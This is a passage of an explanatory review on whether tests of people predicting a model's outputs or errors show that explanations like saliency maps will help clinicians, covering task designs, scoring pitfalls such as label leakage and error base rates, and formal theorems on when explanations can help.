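# Do tests in which people predict a model's errors show whether explanations will help other users, such as clinicians?

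## How people are asked to predict a model, and how the answers are scored

Explainable AI research tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to the people who use them. Many of these models are classifiers, which assign a case, such as a scan, a patient record or a loan application, to one of several classes. The user sees the class but usually not how the model arrived at it. An explanation is information about why a model gave an output. One way to test whether an explanation helps is to see whether people who have it predict the model's outputs or mistakes better than people who do not.

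A hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a classifier of this kind. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm hadn't accounted for the patient's leukemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which relays her account from the Wall Street Journal, reports that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol once the system had flagged a patient. Nurses needed a physician's approval to override it, and Beebe said she could face disciplinary action if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs.

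Beebe had a theory about the model and where it would fail. A list of the measurements that set off the alert might have confirmed her theory or shown that it was wrong, but it might also have made a false alarm look justified.

Such a list is called a feature attribution. It scores each input feature or word by how much it influenced the output. For images, the scores form a saliency map, a heat map that highlights the most influential parts of the picture. Other methods retrieve similar examples from the model's training data or produce a written reason for the output.

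For years researchers had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that most evaluation relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They noted that a system that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because people have tested it thoroughly in use and its mistakes do little harm. They argued that a model needs an explanation when the formal statement of its problem is incomplete. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a clinical model built to control cholesterol may not account for whether patients will keep taking the drug. An explanation can reveal such gaps if people can use it.

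A model's simulatability is the degree to which people can predict its outputs. Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do with a new case. Researchers can score that prediction as right or wrong however much the person likes the explanation, so it is a more objective measure than opinion.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users carry out the real task. If a tool is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher counts the errors they catch or the new facts they find. In a lighter version, the experts do only part of the task. For both versions, Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a demanding comparison with how much human-written explanations help other people do the same work.

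Human-grounded evaluation tests real people on a simplified task, and lay participants can stand in for experts. It costs less and draws on a far larger pool of people. The simplified task should keep the essential features of the application. Most tests in which people predict a model's behavior are of this kind, as are tests in which people see two explanations and pick the better one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation has no human participants. The researcher scores explanations by a formal property, such as how few features they contain, as a proxy for usefulness. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that explanations of the same type work.

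*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers with keywords on explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included some form of human study. Prediction tests with lay participants are therefore among the few better-grounded studies in the literature, even though they don't test people on the real task.

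In 2017, researchers did not yet know how far a result at one level of evaluation supports a claim at another. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in every cell. Researchers could use it to work out which features of a task determine the kind of explanation it needs. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application, so Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing guesses about those features with cheaper human-grounded studies in the meantime.

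### The tasks

In **forward simulation**, the participant sees an input and predicts what the model will output. The output stays hidden until the participant answers, and in many tests it stays hidden afterwards too. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed showing the explanation next to the input. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) kept explanations separate from the test inputs. Their participants studied examples with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations added, and then repeated their predictions for the new inputs. The task relies on a person's general understanding of the model, since they have to apply what they learned from some cases to others.

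In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line plots of artificial data. Each plot had a highlighted stretch that marked, with varying accuracy, the part a simulated classifier had used. Participants assigned each plot to Class A or Class B as they thought the classifier would. They learned the classifier's answer after each of 20 training trials, then completed 20 test trials without feedback. Both the data and the rule were invented, so nobody could succeed through prior knowledge. Some participants who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. Good prediction is evidence of understanding, but a mistaken rule can sometimes produce the same answers.

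In **counterfactual simulation**, the participant sees an input, the model's output for it, and a version of the input that the researcher has changed, then predicts the model's output for the changed version. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this test with a language model that answered yes-or-no questions. A starter question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up whether it could outrun a sports car. In one phase, participants saw the starter question, the answer of a "robot" and the follow-up. In the other, they also read the robot's written reasons. For every follow-up, they guessed the robot's answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they reached their guess.

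This task tests a more local ability than forward simulation does. The participant has to know which parts of this particular input the output depends on, and whether the change affects them. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed a harder task, in which people say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal instead had people predict the output after a given change, because prediction is easier to run on many cases. If most changes leave the output as it was, though, a participant can do well by repeating the original output every time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose the changed inputs so that the output stayed the same for half of them.

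In **failure prediction**, the participant sees the input and says whether the model will get it right, before seeing the output. *Do explanations make VQA models more predictable to a human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used this task with a model that answers questions about photographs. Participants saw a photograph and a question such as "What color is the umbrella?" and guessed whether the model would answer correctly. Some of the model's errors followed patterns that an attentive person could notice. For example, when a question was about the colour of a small object, the model might give the dominant colour of the whole scene. A participant who has noticed this can expect a wrong answer about a small red umbrella in a green park.

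Failure prediction requires participants to have a sense of the model's weak spots and of how hard each case is, but they don't have to know which wrong answer the model will give. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested that knowledge in a separate task, forward simulation, in which participants picked the model's exact answer from a list of its possible answers. A raw score for failure prediction means little by itself. In their study, always guessing that the model would be right gave 58.29% accuracy, and participants who had no practice with the model reached 62.66%, only about four points more.

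**Wrong-label guessing.** Participants are told that the model has made a mistake and try to name the wrong label it gave. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), crowd workers saw a photograph and its correct label, with or without saliency maps, and chose the model's label from five options. The task tests whether people can see what the model could have confused the picture with, but not whether they would have noticed the mistake, because the experimenter has already told them about it. Outside the laboratory, a user who knows the correct answer and knows that the model got it wrong has little left to decide.

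In an **error detection** task, the participant sees the input and the model's output, but not the correct answer, and judges whether the output is wrong. Beebe was in this position, as is anyone who uses a decision support tool. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) included this task alongside a simulation task in a study of salary predictions. Participants read a profile with eight features, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, together with the model's prediction of whether the person earned more than $100,000 a year. They then said whether the prediction was correct.

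Error detection depends on different knowledge from failure prediction because participants can see the model's output. They can compare it with the answer they would have given, so someone who knows the subject well but knows nothing about the model can catch many errors. Conversely, a person might always predict correctly that a model will label a certain kind of lump benign, yet have no idea that the lump is malignant. That person would do well at forward simulation, which scores predictions against the model's output, but could still fail at error detection, which requires working out the true answer.

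Another task, verification, can be confused with error detection. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes experiments on invented aliens, whose preferences and illnesses participants could not have known beforehand. Besides simulation and counterfactual tasks, participants did a verification task, in which they checked whether a recommendation was consistent with the explanation and the observations. This tests whether a person can follow the explanation, but an output can be consistent with its explanation and still be wrong if the model relies on something irrelevant.

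### Simulation gain

Prediction accuracy by itself mixes what people learned from the explanation with what they would have guessed anyway. Researchers therefore subtract:

simulation gain = prediction accuracy with explanations − prediction accuracy without them

If participants correctly predict 62% of outputs without explanations and 70% with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. A negative gain means the explanations misled or distracted people.

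The two accuracies can come from the same people, tested before and after they receive explanations, or from separate groups. Testing the same people removes differences in skill between groups, but people may do better the second time just because they have already seen the material. Another group that takes both rounds without explanations would measure this improvement. Separate groups avoid the problem but need more participants to give an equally precise answer.

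The gain from explanations also depends on how well participants predict without them. When Hong and Roth used language models in place of human predictors, the same step-by-step explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by 30 points on average and a stronger model's by 15. The stronger model had predicted more of the answers correctly without explanations. A gain near zero can mean that the explanations were useless, that participants hardly needed them, or that the study was too small to detect a difference.

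### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can raise prediction accuracy by revealing the model's output. LIME, a widely used attribution method, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around a single case. Hase and Bansal point out that its display includes the predicted probability of each class, so a participant who sees it next to the input can read off the answer. Written explanations can also reveal the output, though less directly. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a quiz question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the choices "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", so a participant can predict that the model chose "exhaustion" without understanding the model.

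An explanation leaks the label when an observer can recover the model's output from the explanation alone. Written explanations usually do this. In two collections of explanations written by people, Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% and 97% leaked the label. They did not consider leakage a fault, because a good reason often makes its conclusion obvious, but they were concerned about its effect on the score. They therefore grouped the cases by whether the explanation leaked the label, computed the simulation gain within each group, and took the unweighted average of the two gains.

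Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and produce a gain of 30 points, while the other 20 produce none. The ordinary gain is 24 points, and the adjusted gain, which averages the two groups equally, is 15. The adjustment keeps the larger group from dominating, but all 15 points still come from explanations that leak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) makes essentially the same objection, that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem, especially when trivial explanations give away the label. In the extreme case, an explainer could print a full stop for every positive output and a comma for every negative one, and an observer who learned the code would predict perfectly.

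Hase and Bansal separate explained examples from test cases, which more thoroughly prevents explanations from revealing the model's output but makes the test less realistic. A clinician using a diagnostic tool gets an explanation of the case they must decide, whereas this test measures whether people draw general lessons from explanations of other cases. In error detection, an explanation that reveals the output does no harm because participants already see the output.

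### Participants who answer with their own view of the truth

The easiest way to predict an accurate model's output is to name the true label without considering the model. For example, if a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, a person who always recognises the true label can give it as their prediction each time. These predictions match the model's output in the 900 cases it gets right and fail in the 100 it gets wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. The person has shown no knowledge of the model, yet any explanation has to improve on that score.

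Real participants also tend to predict that a model will give the answer they believe is correct. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers which of two labels an image classifier had given to a photograph, such as a barn it had labelled a flagpole. Participants without explanations predicted 85.3% of the classifier's correct outputs but only 32.5% of its errors. They did worse on the errors when the categories were more familiar, because they expected the classifier to find easy what they found easy themselves. They did this even though the researchers had told them that the classifier sometimes made mistakes and had asked them to guess its label. Hong and Roth similarly told their participants to predict the model's answer and set aside their own belief, but the results of Yang and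 colleagues suggest that such instructions don't stop people from projecting their beliefs onto the model.

Two other remedies change the test material. One is to use a domain in which participants have no view of the truth, such as the invented aliens or the artificial plots of Baer and colleagues. But results from people with no relevant knowledge may not apply to users who have a great deal of it. The more common remedy is to include equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. A person who always names the true label then scores 50%, and anything higher requires predicting some of the errors. A balanced test still needs a baseline without explanations, because it is possible to predict some errors without them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave balanced tests to language models, which scored above 70% on several datasets with only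 the task description and the class names. To score that high, the models had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, probably because the same cases were hard for them.

### Distractors that are too easy

In a multiple-choice test, a right answer is weaker evidence that someone understands the model if the wrong options are easy to rule out. Shen and Huang drew their four wrong options at random from the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. If a classifier has mistaken one breed of terrier for another, the options may be the second breed and four unrelated things, such as a teapot or a lorry. A person can then pick the right option just because it resembles what is in the photograph. Workers who saw no saliency maps chose correctly 81% of the time in one experiment and 73% in another, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

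That limits how much an explanation can help, while leaving plenty of room for it to distract. It also changes what the test measures, since resemblance to the photograph depends more on the photograph than on the model. The question is harder and more informative when the options are labels that the model tends to confuse. Yang and colleagues chose the alternative this way for photographs their classifier had labelled correctly.

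### Test sets with too many errors

Adding model errors to a test stops people from scoring well just by giving the correct answers, but it can also reverse the apparent effect of an explanation. Suppose users flag the outputs they believe are wrong. Without an explanation, they flag 40% of the model's errors and 20% of its correct outputs. With one, they flag 60% of the errors and 25% of the correct outputs. Whether the explanation raises or lowers their accuracy depends on the share of errors in the test.

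| Out of 1,000 cases | Half are errors | A tenth are errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, without → with explanation | 200 → 300 of 500 | 40 → 60 of 100 |
| False alarms, without → with explanation | 100 → 125 of 500 | 180 → 225 of 900 |
| Accuracy, without → with explanation | 60% → 67.5% | 76% → 73.5% |

The users behave identically in both columns. If *p* is the share of cases that are errors, the change in accuracy equals *p* times the rise in errors flagged, minus (1 − *p*) times the rise in false alarms. With rises of 20 and 5 points, the explanation leaves accuracy unchanged when a fifth of the cases are errors, and lowers it when fewer are.

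Accuracy may be the wrong measure here anyway. In the right-hand column, a user who never flagged anything would score 90%, better than anyone who tried. The explanation leads users to catch 20 more errors but also to raise 45 more false alarms. That is an improvement if a missed error does more than 2.25 times the harm of a false alarm, and the ratio depends on the application.

Yang and colleagues' results show the same reversal in real data. Their test contained 100 errors and 50 correct outputs. Participants who received both example images and saliency maps predicted 44.0% of the errors, compared with 32.5% in the group without explanations. They predicted 78.9% of the correct outputs, compared with 85.3% in the group without explanations. Overall accuracy was 55.0% with explanations and 49.8% without. If the same rates held for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, explanations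 would lower participants' accuracy from about 80% to about 75%.

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise, helps to interpret such shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to people who accept or reject an AI system's recommendations. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the judge can tell sound outputs from flawed ones. The criterion (c) measures how much evidence of a problem the judge wants before rejecting an output, so a lower value means a more suspicious judge. Accuracy can change because people see errors better or because they have become more suspicious in general.

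In the invented example, d′ rises from 0.59 to 0.93 and the criterion falls from 0.55 to 0.21. In the group averages of Yang and colleagues, the criterion also falls, from 0.75 to 0.48, but d′ rises only from roughly 0.60 to 0.65. The explanations seem to have made participants more inclined to expect a mistake without making them much better at telling where it would be. Yang and colleagues say the explanations weakened people's assumption that the classifier sees what they see. That effect would be more useful to users who trust a model too much than to users who already doubt every alert.

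Recalculating a score for a different share of errors assumes that people would behave as they did in the test, but they probably would not. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports the same effect in radiologists. The experiment slipped extra cases into the ordinary workflow of a breast screening practice, which brought the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory session in which cancers were common.

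A test full of errors can make people more vigilant than they would be with a model that is nearly always right. In an experiment reported in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a mock model drew boxes around supposed targets in a search display. As its accuracy rose, participants became more likely to accept a box that contained the wrong item. When they recognised that the model was doing badly, they searched the displays thoroughly.

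Researchers who want to measure how well people know a model have good reason to include extra cases that it gets wrong, and Poché and colleagues recommend doing so. Papantonis and Belle selected cases on which their model was right 75% of the time, instead of its usual 82%, to bring its accuracy closer to that of lay participants. Raising the share of errors distorts the overall results, but a study can partly correct for this by reporting results for correct and incorrect outputs separately, so that readers can apply the error rate of their own setting. However, only a test with a realistic share of errors can show how people behave when errors are rare.

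### Three questions of transfer

Even a prediction test that avoids all these problems covers only one kind of material, one group of people and one task. A finding about an explanation method transfers if it also holds when one of these changes.

Whether results transfer to another domain depends partly on the images being explained. A saliency map on a photograph of a barn marks things that most people can name, but on a chest X-ray it marks patches of grey, and whether a patch matters may depend on faint differences that the map doesn't show. The model may also make different kinds of mistakes on X-rays.

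Results from one group of users may not hold for another, even when the material stays the same. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the user's experience with the task among the factors likely to change what a good explanation looks like, since experienced people take in information in different units from beginners. A radiologist may learn more from a saliency map than a crowd worker does, or may learn nothing because the map highlights what the radiologist had already seen.

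A clinician who uses a diagnostic tool has to decide, often quickly, whether to follow its advice, which is a different task from predicting its output. The clinician has to avoid overreliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong, without rejecting advice that is right. Doshi-Velez and Kim named time as another factor that could alter the need for explanation, because a user at the bedside must understand an explanation at once, while a scientist may study it for hours.

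A decision can also depend on things outside the model. Scientific American describes a nurse named Hart, whose charge nurse told him to give a patient intravenous fluids because the hospital's AI system had flagged her for sepsis. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing to keep up, so he warned that the routine amount of fluids could end up in her lungs, and he refused to give them. The alert may well have been correct, but a nurse who could have predicted it perfectly would still have had to decide whether to give the fluids.

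## What theory says about when a result should carry over

No set of experiments could cover every combination of material, user and task, so some researchers have tried to work out by argument what an explanation can add. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, begin with three functions of a case X:

- *f*(X) is the true label.
- *g*(X) is the label the model gives.
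- *z*(X) is 1 when *f*(X) and *g*(X) differ, which means the model is wrong, and 0 when they match.

A person approximates each function, and a test measures how close the approximation is. Forward simulation tests the approximation of *g*. Failure prediction, with the output hidden, and error detection, with the output shown, both test the approximation of *z*. A clinician's own diagnosis depends on the approximation of *f*. Chen, Feng and colleagues sorted 32 earlier papers this way and knew of no quantitative measure of understanding that fell outside these three categories.

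When there are only two possible labels, anyone who sees the model's output and knows whether it is wrong (*z*) also knows the correct label (*f*), because if one label is wrong the other must be right. But someone who knows that the model chose the wrong diagnosis from a dozen still has eleven possible diagnoses to consider.

People also bring knowledge of the subject, which Chen, Feng and colleagues call task-specific intuitions, though these can be mistaken. For a prostate scan, they might include ideas about where the prostate lies and the link between dark areas and tumours. Being able to tell a heat map's colours apart doesn't count, because it has nothing to do with cancer.

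### Knowing the answer and seeing the output

In an emulation task, such as recognising objects or sorting articles by topic, people know the right answer. Their judgement supplies the true labels, and the model learns to imitate it. In a discovery task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't reliably know the answer. Many real tasks lie between the two.

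What an explanation can add depends on the type of task and on whether the person sees the model's output.

| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Emulation task** | The person knows the true label but has to predict the model's | The person compares the two labels and sees every error |
| **Discovery task** | The person knows neither label | The person knows the model's label but not whether it is right |

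Prediction tests on everyday photographs are mostly emulation tasks in which the model's output is hidden, whereas a clinician using a diagnostic tool usually has a discovery task and can see the output. The two settings therefore differ in both the type of task and whether the person sees the model's output.

### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers cases where the output is hidden. In these cases, an explanation that comes from *g* alone can improve a person's predictions of the model in both emulation and discovery tasks, because the explanation and the output have a common source and so one carries information about the other. The theorem assumes that the person uses the available information rationally, so real people may not achieve the simulation gain that it shows is possible.

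Theorem 2 covers cases where the person sees the model's output. If we assume nothing about the person's intuitions, an explanation derived only from *g* cannot improve their knowledge of the true label or of the model's errors beyond what the output already gives them. In an emulation task, they can see every error without help. In a discovery task, the model and the case together determine the explanation, so it would be the same whatever the true label was. Chen, Feng and colleagues also assume that the output is the best prediction *g* can make, so the explanation can't contain a clue that the model failed to use.

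It follows that complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone, is impossible in a discovery task without further assumptions about the person's intuitions (Corollary 2.1). Someone who knows nothing about the subject should follow the model.

Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. The model labels an article "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with the label "sports", which will help it predict the model's output for other articles. But it still doesn't know what sports are, so it can't tell whether the label is right.

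### How subject knowledge makes an explanation useful

A person who knows something about the subject can compare the explanation with that knowledge in two ways. They can judge relevance, which is whether the model used the right information. For example, they have reason to doubt a prediction that a defendant will reoffend if it rests on race. They can also judge mechanism, which is whether the model used the information in the right way. Someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely will distrust a model that treats a degree as a sign of higher risk.

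Both checks are limited by what the person knows. Chen, Feng and colleagues use the word "Chicago" as an example of something that should not mark a hotel review as fake, but later explain why it was a real clue in one dataset. The fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A user who judged relevance by common sense would have rejected a sound prediction, although the explanation could also have taught them something new about fake reviews.

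### Explanations that reveal uncertainty

A model's best guess can still have a high chance of being wrong. Suppose a model labels 200 scans malignant, 100 with 95% confidence and 100 with 60%, and is right at those rates. It is then wrong on 5 scans in the first group and 40 in the second. A person who sees only the labels has to treat every scan as having a 22.5% chance of error, while a person who also sees the confidence knows that an error is eight times as likely in the second group as in the first.

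An explanation that reveals the model's uncertainty, as LIME's display of class probabilities does, can therefore improve a user's knowledge of *z* even if the user knows nothing about medicine. Theorem 2 doesn't account for this because its proof treats all of *g* as known, but the user knows only the label that *g* gave. This is less of a problem for the corollary. If the model is 60% confident that a case is malignant, "malignant" is still the more likely label, so the alien should follow the model every time and can't be more accurate than it is. Knowing the model's confidence is more useful to someone who has another option in doubtful cases, such as ordering another test.

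Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a related result about an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and the model's output and knows how often each combination occurs with each true state. An explanation adds nothing for this decision-maker, because it contains only information they already have. By the same reasoning, the output adds nothing either if they can see everything the model saw. Real people can benefit from both because they don't extract all the information in a case, such as a scan. A decision-maker who knows nothing about how cases or outputs relate to the truth would need a more direct kind of explanation, such as the probability that the output is correct.

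Explanations can hold information about errors even when they don't state a probability. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for a set of pixels that guarantees a model's output, meaning that small changes to all the other pixels cannot alter it. For one model that read handwritten digits, the set averaged 177 pixels when the model was right and 399 when it was wrong. The set's size was about as good as the model's confidence for detecting errors. Although these explanations came from the model alone, a person who knew nothing about digits could have learned something about *z* by counting the pixels.

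Feature attributions can also help predict a model's errors when its confidence is already known. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) describes a second program trained to judge whether a question-answering model was right. The program used the model's confidence, simple properties of the text, and attributions grouped by type of word, such as how much weight the model had put on proper nouns in the question. On texts with a planted sentence meant to fool the model, attributions raised the program's accuracy from 63.6% to 70.3%. On two ordinary sets of questions, they added only about one percentage point. Attributions may have helped more on the altered texts because the planted sentences gave many of the errors there a common cause.

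In both studies, the signal became useful only after someone had compared the model's outputs with true labels. Ye and Durrett's program, for example, learned from 500 such comparisons. Knowledge of *f* is still necessary, but it can come from a record of the model's errors instead of from the user. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend adding such records to explanations, such as a note that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature.

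Similar cases can supply this knowledge if they come with their true labels. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with a model's help. Feature attributions increased overreliance, but it fell when participants saw two similar training examples with the model's outputs and the true labels. Theorem 2 doesn't apply to these examples, because the true labels come from *f*. Participants overrode the model when they already had a strong view of the answer, when the explanation relied on evidence they rejected, or when they suspected a limitation of the AI.

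### An experiment that removed people's intuitions

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 crowd workers judged whether invented people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave an age and a level of education, such as 24 with a master's degree or 48 with only a middle-school education. Participants saw a simulated model's prediction and which of the two features had mattered more to it. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the features "feature A" and "feature B", so that knowledge of the world was of little use.

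These participants agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real names. People without relevant knowledge leaned towards the model, as they should according to the theory. But half of the predictions contradicted the common belief that education matters most and raises income, so people who followed that belief would have agreed with the model only about half the time. The researchers measured agreement instead of accuracy, and every participant saw explanations, so the comparison between the groups can't show whether explanations improved judgement.

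A narrower comparison kept the prediction the same and changed only the explanation. Seventy participants believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the prediction matched what they would expect, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% if it highlighted age. The more plausible explanation therefore increased agreement by about seven points, which would help when the model is right but could also lead people to accept a wrong answer.

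Chen, Feng and colleagues say the experiment does not directly validate their theorems. They present it as support for the converse idea, that researchers who state their assumptions about people's intuitions can begin to predict when explanations will matter.

### Errors that people can learn to expect

The alien sees one article at a time and never finds out whether the label was right. With feedback, it could learn when the model fails without understanding any of the texts. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues put crowd workers in nearly this position in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019). The workers watched coloured shapes pass along an assembly line and had to decide which were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, which they could accept or replace with the correct answer by pressing a button. Accepting a correct recommendation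 earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

The rule for defects was random, so workers could learn when Marvin was wrong but not how to do the task themselves. In one game, Marvin failed on small circles. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and after several expensive mistakes realised that colour didn't matter.

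Workers earned more when a single combination of features described Marvin's errors than when two were needed. They generally earned less when the objects had more features, because more patterns were possible. Workers improved over time if Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the pattern, even if it got some of those objects right. But they hardly improved when it was wrong on 85% of objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, and only about half chose the better action.

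The payments may partly explain that failure. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting advice on an object outside the pattern when Marvin never failed there, but only 1 cent on average when it failed 15% of the time. Workers who had found the pattern could still have pressed the button out of caution.

The experiment included no explanations, but it shows that a useful one would have to reveal what causes the model's errors. If the cause is simple and consistent, an explanation could point it out and help users avoid some serious mistakes, but users can learn little from scattered errors. Clinicians may also find patterns more slowly than the workers in the experiment, who learned the result of every choice immediately. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether the model was right.

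### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This works even if the AI is less accurate than the person, because checking a route is much quicker than finding one. However, a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

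The argument fits a table of 29 earlier results that Fok and Weld compiled. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

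Most explanations in the table were feature attributions, which show what influenced a model's answer but not whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld describe a model that labels a film review positive and highlights its praise, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A user may also reject a right answer because the model reached it for a bad reason. Sometimes an attribution exposes an error, as when it shows that a model diagnosed lung cancer from an artefact outside the lung, but the user still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

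Checking also requires subject knowledge, as Chen, Feng and colleagues also argue. For example, the route through the maze is useful only to someone who knows that walls block the way.

Guo and colleagues dispute that explanations must allow checking. A warning that a model is often unreliable doesn't help a radiologist check its answer on a particular scan, but it could lead them to rely more on their own reading. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by about 10 points, even though no highlighted word can prove that a reviewer never stayed at a hotel. But highlighting random words raised accuracy by about 7 points, so much of the benefit may have had little to do with what the explanation contained. Fok and Weld's claim is also about doing better than either the person or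 the AI does alone, which is harder than improving the person's accuracy.

### From photographs to radiographs

The theorems imply that, for lay people, an explanation method could produce a larger simulation gain on chest X-rays than on everyday photographs and still be useless for catching errors. People can predict most correct outputs on photographs just by naming what they see. They couldn't do this with X-rays, so their accuracy without explanations would be closer to guessing. That leaves more room for a simulation gain if they can make sense of the highlighted patches. But, like the alien, they would have no way to judge whether the diagnosis was right.

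A test on dog breeds offers a partial check, since many people can recognise a dog but not its breed. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people a classifier's outputs and asked whether each one was right. With only a confidence score, participants recognised 61% of the errors on general photographs and 42% of those on dogs. The figures were 59% and 39% with a common type of saliency map, and 63% and 33% with similar images. These explanations did not make up for missing knowledge, and the similar images seem to have made people more trusting of wrong breeds. The general photographs were not a pure emulation task, because people who knew every true label would have caught all the errors rather than 61%.

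Whether reading a radiograph is an emulation task or a discovery task depends on where the true labels come from. A good radiologist will usually know the answer if the labels come from a panel of radiologists who read the same images, but even specialists may not know it if the labels come from biopsies or blood tests. Guo and colleagues used blood tests to define heart dysfunction in an analysis of chest X-rays and patient records. An ideal decision-maker could have improved on the best uninformed choice by about 25%. Attributions and similar cases by themselves offered far less improvement, and they added little to the decisions that a computer rule had inferred from radiologists' reports. No clinicians used the explanations, so the analysis shows only how much useful information was available.

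### From lay people to specialists

A radiologist can judge whether the area highlighted by a heat map is relevant, which a lay person can't, and would notice a map centred on an artefact. Many errors are less obvious. A map that highlights a lump may look the same whether the model has labelled it benign or malignant, so it shows the radiologist which area affected the label but not whether the label is correct. The map may then seem sensible and make a wrong label more convincing. Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice can measure how often this happens.

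Checking should work best for findings that are hard to spot but easy to confirm. If a model reports a fracture and marks a faint line that the radiologist overlooked, the radiologist may be able to confirm it by looking again, but no highlight can prove that an image has no fracture. As with the maze, the explanation supports one answer much better than the other. A method that helps specialists confirm findings might therefore do little to stop them from missing disease.

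Specialists also have less to learn from a model that sees what they see. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) divides the effect of AI advice into two parts:

gain from advice = what an ideal user with the same prior information could gain − the loss from using the advice badly

If the model and the radiologist respond to the same shadow, even ideal use of the model would help the radiologist little, and the model's agreement is weaker confirmation than an independent opinion would be. Explanations can reduce the loss from using the model badly, but they can't add information that the model lacks. People with more expertise are better at judging an explanation, but they make fewer errors that it could help them catch. A trainee who can recognise a misplaced highlight but still misses many findings might therefore benefit more than either a lay person or a senior radiologist.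 Comparisons of experts and novices could test this.

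## Prediction tests on image classifiers with lay participants

Photographs of everyday things suit a prediction test because any crowd worker can tell what they show. Most tests of this kind date from 2018 to 2022 and used image classifiers that newer models have overtaken, so they are outdated as a guide to how predictable a model is in 2026. They are still the main evidence on whether lay people can use a saliency map to predict what a model will do, but their results conflict. Maps raised participants' accuracy by about 20 points in one test and lowered it by 10 in another.

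### Naming the wrong label

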